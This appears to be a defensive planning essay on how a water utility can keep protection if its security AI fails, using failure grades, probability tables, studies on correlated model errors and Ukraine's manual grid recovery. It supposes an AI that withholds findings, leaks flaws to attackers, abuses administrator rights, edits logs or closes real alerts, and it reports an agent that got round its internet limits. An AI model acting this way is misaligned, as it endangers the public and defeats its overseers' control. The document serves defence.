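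Once the AI is at work, its instructions should list the systems it may touch, and the company should repeat the list before every risky step. Anthropic's replays suggest that this helps a lot. But Mythos 5 still carried on immediately after a reminder one time in ten, so a firewall also has to enforce the list.

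## Working out what protection remains if the defending AI fails

The water utility can't prove that its defending AI is honest, but it can work out how much protection it would still have if the AI failed. This is its residual protection. The first version of the calculation needs only a list:

1. Write down every safeguard between an attacker and the harm, which here is losing control of the town's pumps.
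2. Next to each one, write which AI model it uses, who developed that model, and whether the AI can change the safeguard's settings.
3. Assume that the model has failed, and cross out every safeguard that fails with it.
4. Count what is left.

The utility should count the protections that remain at each of three grades of failure. It doesn't have to decide whether the cause was error, compromise, misuse or misalignment, because the count depends on how far the failure goes. At the first grade, the AI **withholds** help by searching less thoroughly than it could or not reporting what it finds. At the second, it also **leaks** flaws, passwords and network plans to an attacker. At the third, it also **attacks** the utility using its own permissions.

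### Eight safeguards that shrink to one

Suppose the utility counts eight safeguards. The software company searches its program for flaws and reviews its patches. An AI watches the utility's network at night, and an outside contractor checks the AI's alerts. The utility has a firewall between the office and the plant, a second login step for remote users, a nightly backup, and manual switches on the pumps.

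The first three safeguards all run on the same model, and the contractor, when asked, confirms that its service does too. If the model withholds, the utility loses four of its eight safeguards. If it leaks, the other four still work, but the attacker knows the firewall's exceptions and where the backups are. If it attacks, only the hand switches are left, because it has administrator rights over the firewall, the login system and the backup server.

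The utility can restore three safeguards without buying much. It can remove the AI's rights over the firewall and the login system, and keep a copy of the backup on a disk in a locked cupboard.

The table gives the general result.

| Safeguard | The AI withholds | The AI leaks | The AI attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound past patches | Old flaws stay closed, but new ones stay open | Old flaws stay closed, but the attacker learns which known flaws are still open | They hold unless the AI can install other software |
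| Machine-checked proofs | They hold for whatever the specification covers | They hold, but the attacker learns what the specification leaves out | They hold only while the machines run the program that the proof describes |
| Network separation | It holds | It holds, but the attacker knows every exception | It holds if the AI can't change the firewall |
| Backups | They hold | They hold, but the attacker knows where they are | Only offline copies survive, and recent ones may contain the AI's changes |
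| Human staff | They can act, but the AI doesn't warn them | They can act once they discover the leak | They can act only through accounts and phones that the AI doesn't control |
| Manual operation | It works | It works | It works if the hand switches override the controllers |

How much a leak matters depends on how many known flaws are still open. On Anthropic's May 2026 figures for serious open-source flaws (those reported, minus those patched, plus those confirmed but not yet reported), a model that leaked its findings could have given an attacker

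530 − 75 + 827 = 1,282

serious flaws. People had the same list, though, so they could at least have restricted access to the affected programs. Nobody can do that for a flaw that the AI has withheld from its owner and passed to an attacker.

### One failure that disables several safeguards

Counting safeguards treats them all as equally good. A rough calculation can improve on a count if it allows for common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once.

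Suppose three safeguards each have a 0.1 chance of failing to stop an attack. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Now suppose all three rely on one AI, which has a 0.05 chance of being misaligned and disabling them all. The table shows the calculation for this case and for two attempts to improve it.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance that everything fails |
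|---|---|---|
| Three independent safeguards | 0.1³ | 0.001 |
| The same three, with a 5% chance of a misaligned AI | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ | 0.051 |
| Each safeguard's own failure rate cut to 0.01 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01³ | 0.050 |
| The original three, plus a fourth that doesn't depend on the AI and fails with probability 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.051 | 0.005 |

The common cause makes total failure about 50 times as likely. Making each safeguard ten times as reliable barely reduces the risk, because nearly all of what remains comes from the AI. Adding a mediocre fourth safeguard that doesn't depend on the AI cuts the risk by a factor of ten. The AI's developer would have to reduce the chance of misalignment from 5 per cent to about 0.4 per cent to get the same result.

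All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured the chance that a given model is misaligned. A reader who thinks it is 1 per cent can replace 0.05 with 0.01, which gives 0.011 without the fourth safeguard and 0.001 with it.

Reliability engineers use similar arithmetic for machinery. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software manual, describes the most basic version, which assumes that every component in a group fails when the common cause occurs. That assumption is too pessimistic for an AI that only withholds work, since it may still do most of its job. But common-cause failure is a well-founded concern. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, says that when a plant has a safety problem, the increased chance of a common-cause failure is often a large part of the risk.

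The 0.1 for the fourth safeguard must also be its failure rate against this attacker. A firewall that stops nine out of ten outsiders may do much worse against an AI that has read the firewall's rules every day for a year. If the firewall fails half the time against that AI, the total rises from 0.005 to about 0.025.

### Whether a second model counts as independent

A second model from another developer is useful for finding flaws and reviewing patches. Whether it could also be the utility's fourth safeguard depends on how often the two models fail together.

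Engineers once asked the same question about human programmers. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system follows the majority. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two US universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

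Individually, 23 of the 27 programs were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the number expected from independent failures at 127. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined appeared in programs from different universities. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases.

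Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not apply to other programs. They concluded that using several versions can help less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is pointless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Using the same specification, 23 models each wrote the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. In the million further tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many had made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle sometimes contains them.

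Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs, while a group of three that followed the majority failed on 131. But 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. The other 5,452 failed on about 416 inputs each on average, and none failed on more than 419. Voting therefore seems to have removed the mistakes that programs made alone but had almost no effect on the big shared one.

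In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found something similar on 224 programming problems. Groups of five programs achieved 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have given, but only 24 per cent when all five came from the same model. Giving a model different instructions made almost no difference, which is a problem for a company that relies on several narrow agents running on one model. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a program must accept. The login flaw is this type of mistake, since it appears only when a name is longer than the program allows for.

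Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. So two developers' names in the second column of the utility's list don't guarantee two independent safeguards.

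It isn't clear whether AI models will share more or fewer errors as they improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models had more errors in common, even across developers. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs written by stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The second study is closer to cyberdefence because it tested programming rather than general knowledge, but neither study measured security flaws.

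A company can at least measure the overlap before choosing a pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended questions, since answers that share patterns compress better together. On a scale where 0 means no more shared errors than chance, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086, so choosing a dissimilar pair roughly halved the excess shared errors but didn't eliminate them.

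### Where several models help most

Much depends on how the company combines the answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but it was difficult to know which one.

When several models search for flaws, the company can check each report by running the input that comes with it, so it doesn't need a majority of the models to agree. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that some models often caught flaws that others missed. But *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found some code samples that every model got wrong. That paper argues for buying a specialised security model, but the one it tested failed on those samples too.

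Extra models seem to help less with repair. In *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, only two of the 56 flaws were repaired by exactly one of the 14 models.

Verdicts are even harder to check, because an engineer can't test the claim that an alert is harmless by rerunning it. If two models both dismiss an alert, they may share a blind spot and have missed a real intrusion, so disagreement between them is more informative. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, which turned red whenever the programs disagreed. The utility could similarly call the engineer whenever two models disagree about an alert, although this won't help when both are wrong in the same way.

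### Shared errors and shared aims

These experiments measured honest mistakes, so they don't show how often two models would both be misaligned, or would cooperate if they were. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that using several alignment techniques adds protection only to the extent that those techniques fail under different conditions. This fits Demski's warning that different companies train their AI in similar ways.

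To see how much this matters, suppose the fourth safeguard is a second AI that fails with probability 0.1 when it is honest. Let c be the chance that the second AI is misaligned if the first one is. The chance that everything fails is then about

0.05 × (c + (1 − c) × 0.1),

leaving out the tiny chance that all four fail for unrelated reasons. If c = 0.05, so that one model's misalignment says nothing about the other's, the total is about 0.007. This is nearly as good as the AI-independent safeguard's 0.005. If c = 0.5, the total is about 0.028, and if c = 1 it is 0.05, which means that the second AI has added almost nothing.

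Nobody knows c, and testing is unlikely to determine it. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli about ordinary software, argues that experiments can't establish independence between programs when failures have to be extremely rare. If two AIs each misbehave independently once in 1,000 decisions, they misbehave together once in a million. Confirming that rate would take about 3 million trials in which they never misbehaved together. A second model is worth having, but the utility shouldn't count it as a separate safeguard against misalignment.

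### Safeguards that don't need the AI

Anthropic recommends several controls that improve security "without depending on any single patch landing in time", including stricter default settings, multi-factor authentication and thorough logs. But these controls may still depend on the defending AI if it chooses the settings or can edit the logs. They belong in the last column of the utility's list only if someone other than the AI runs them.

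The plant's controllers should be on a network that nobody can reach from the office or the internet. The utility can still send readings from the pumps to the monitoring AI through a one-way link, a device that physically can't carry anything back. A hostile AI could misreport the readings, but it couldn't send a command to a pump.

This gives up the convenience the utility bought the remote-access program for. When a pump trips at night, the engineer has to drive in. If that happens 50 times a year and takes two extra hours each time, it adds 100 hours of work a year, and water pressure could fall while the engineer is on the road. A less disruptive compromise is to let people see the controls remotely but not change them. Eurasia Review makes this distinction for contractors, whose need to monitor equipment shouldn't give them unlimited power to change how it runs.

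Separation also has weaknesses. Technicians have to carry software updates to the controllers on a laptop or memory stick, and if the AI wrote an update, its code reaches the controllers despite the separation.

**Multi-factor authentication** asks a user for something besides a password, such as a code from a small device. StrategicRisk's *New analysis reveals which cybersecurity controls are most effective* reports an insurance broker's finding that firms that use it broadly are 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack. It has to cover all remote logins, all administrator accounts and all critical data. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the broker's Scott Stransky said many companies use it on only some systems so that they can say they have it.

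The figure is modest, and part of it may be due to the many other things that careful firms do well. The same analysis found that installing patches for serious flaws within seven days halves the chance of an incident, so authentication does not replace patching.

The utility also has to run the second login step outside the flawed program. The flaw lets an intruder change the program's record of whether the password was correct, and if the same program checks the code from the device, the intruder may be able to change that result too. A separate gateway would have to accept the code before anyone could reach the login page. The gateway would not stop a defending AI that can register new devices, because it could register one for itself.

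An AI with administrator rights can delete every backup it can reach, so the utility must keep at least one offline. An offline backup can still be too recent to help. If the utility makes a backup every week and keeps the last eight, a change the AI made to the pump settings ten weeks ago will be in all eight. The utility should therefore also keep one backup from before the AI had permission to change anything, and a printed copy of the correct pump settings.

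Restoring a backup doesn't prove that the attacker has gone. Eurasia Review advises checking passwords, settings and the physical process before giving systems their full powers back. For the utility, the physical check means comparing the pressure shown on the screen with the reading on a gauge on the pipe. If the defending AI runs this check, the utility is relying on the very system it suspects.

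### Ukraine's return to manual control

The best-known test of manual operation took place in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. CyOTE, a US programme that studies attacks on industrial equipment, reports in its *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) that intruders broke into three electricity distribution companies and opened the breakers at more than 50 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The intruders had probably got in through deceptive emails, which they began sending as early as May 2014.

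The attackers also targeted the means of recovery. E&E News reports that a program called KillDisk erased part of the software the operators needed to restart the system remotely. Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack* adds that the attackers wrote malicious firmware, which is software built into a device. Restoring a server from a backup doesn't repair a device with bad firmware, so a plant also needs spare parts.

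The companies' field staff restored power by driving to the substations, switching them from automatic to manual mode and closing the breakers by hand. The training organisation SANS says power was back everywhere within three to six hours, while the control system was still infected. The substations still had manual controls from Soviet times, and E&E News quotes a US official crediting crews who knew where the breakers were.

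Ukraine's recovery is good evidence that manual operation can work when skilled attackers control the computers, and staff didn't need to understand the attack before restoring power. But it was a fairly small test. E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rates the effect on the country's power system as low, because few of its customers lost power and the outage was short. SANS warns that companies that rely more on automation may be unable to restore much of their network manually. An AI that defended hundreds of utilities could also attack them all on the same day, leaving none able to lend crews to another.

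Manual operation is also hard to keep up. Hunton says the Ukrainian operators worked under constraints for a substantial time after the power returned. Keeping one person at a pumping station around the clock takes

24 × 7 / 40 = 4.2

full-time staff. With five stations, the utility would need 21 people, far more than its small day shift. It could instead send two people round to fill the town's storage tanks, one station after another, but they would soon be exhausted. Manual control therefore gives the utility a few days to rebuild its computers. If the offline backup takes two weeks to restore, the utility needs either a faster backup or an agreement with its neighbours about staff.

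The equipment needs checking as well. On some modern pumps, the "manual" button only sends a request to the controller, so it wouldn't work if the AI had changed the controller's software. The utility needs a switch wired directly to the motor and an operator who has used it.

### When the defending AI is withdrawn

The utility can also lose its defending AI without any attack. In September 2026, after an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had tools. The Press Trust of India reported this as a pause in training, so it isn't evidence that any customer lost a security service. But a defending AI needs tools for most of its work, such as running a fuzzer, isolating a laptop or installing a patch. A similar pause that covered customers would leave them with a model that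 could only give advice.

Such a pause could come just when customers most need to check what the model has done to their networks, because a developer is most likely to withdraw a model just after finding that it misbehaves. All the customers would lose the model at once, and contractors would have more calls for help than they could answer. The utility also couldn't plan for a pause of fixed length, because OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

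The utility may also want to switch off the AI. If the engineer finds that the AI has closed a real alert, the safe response is to cut its access that night and investigate. A manager who knows that nobody can run the network without the AI will be tempted to leave it on until Monday.

A second developer's model is more useful against a pause than against misalignment, because one company can pause its model without affecting the other's. A model the utility has downloaded and runs on its own machines is safer still, since nobody can withdraw it. But it will probably be weaker than the model it replaces, it needs suitable computers, and someone must set it up beforehand.

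Without any AI, the utility has to review fewer alerts and reduce the number it receives. Suppose the AI normally handles 60 alerts a day, or 420 a week, and a person needs 20 minutes for each. That is 140 hours of work a week, enough for 3.5 full-time staff. One analyst working 40 hours a week could read 120 of the alerts, leaving 1,200 unread after four weeks. The utility should therefore decide in advance which alerts come first, such as new administrator accounts and logins to the plant network. It should also close remote access while the AI is paused. The engineer would lose some sleep as a result, but there would be far fewer alerts and much less danger of an attack.

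Some skills have to stay with people even if the AI does the work better:

- At the utility, two people should be able to change the firewall, cancel accounts and restore a server without the AI, using passwords that it has never had. Two are necessary because one will sometimes be on holiday.
- Every operator on the rota should be able to run the pumps by hand, and should have a paper map of the valves.
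- At the software company, at least one engineer should understand the login code well enough to repair it, and another should be able to build and sign a release. If the AI has rewritten that code in a way nobody can follow, the company has already lost this skill.

People forget procedures they never use, so the utility should switch the AI off for one working day every three months, which is less than 2 per cent of the working year. Staff can use the day to look up a remote login in the raw logs, restore one server from the offline copy, and run one pump by hand for an hour, recording how long each task takes. The first exercise will probably uncover a dependency missing from the list, such as restoration instructions stored only on a server the AI controls.
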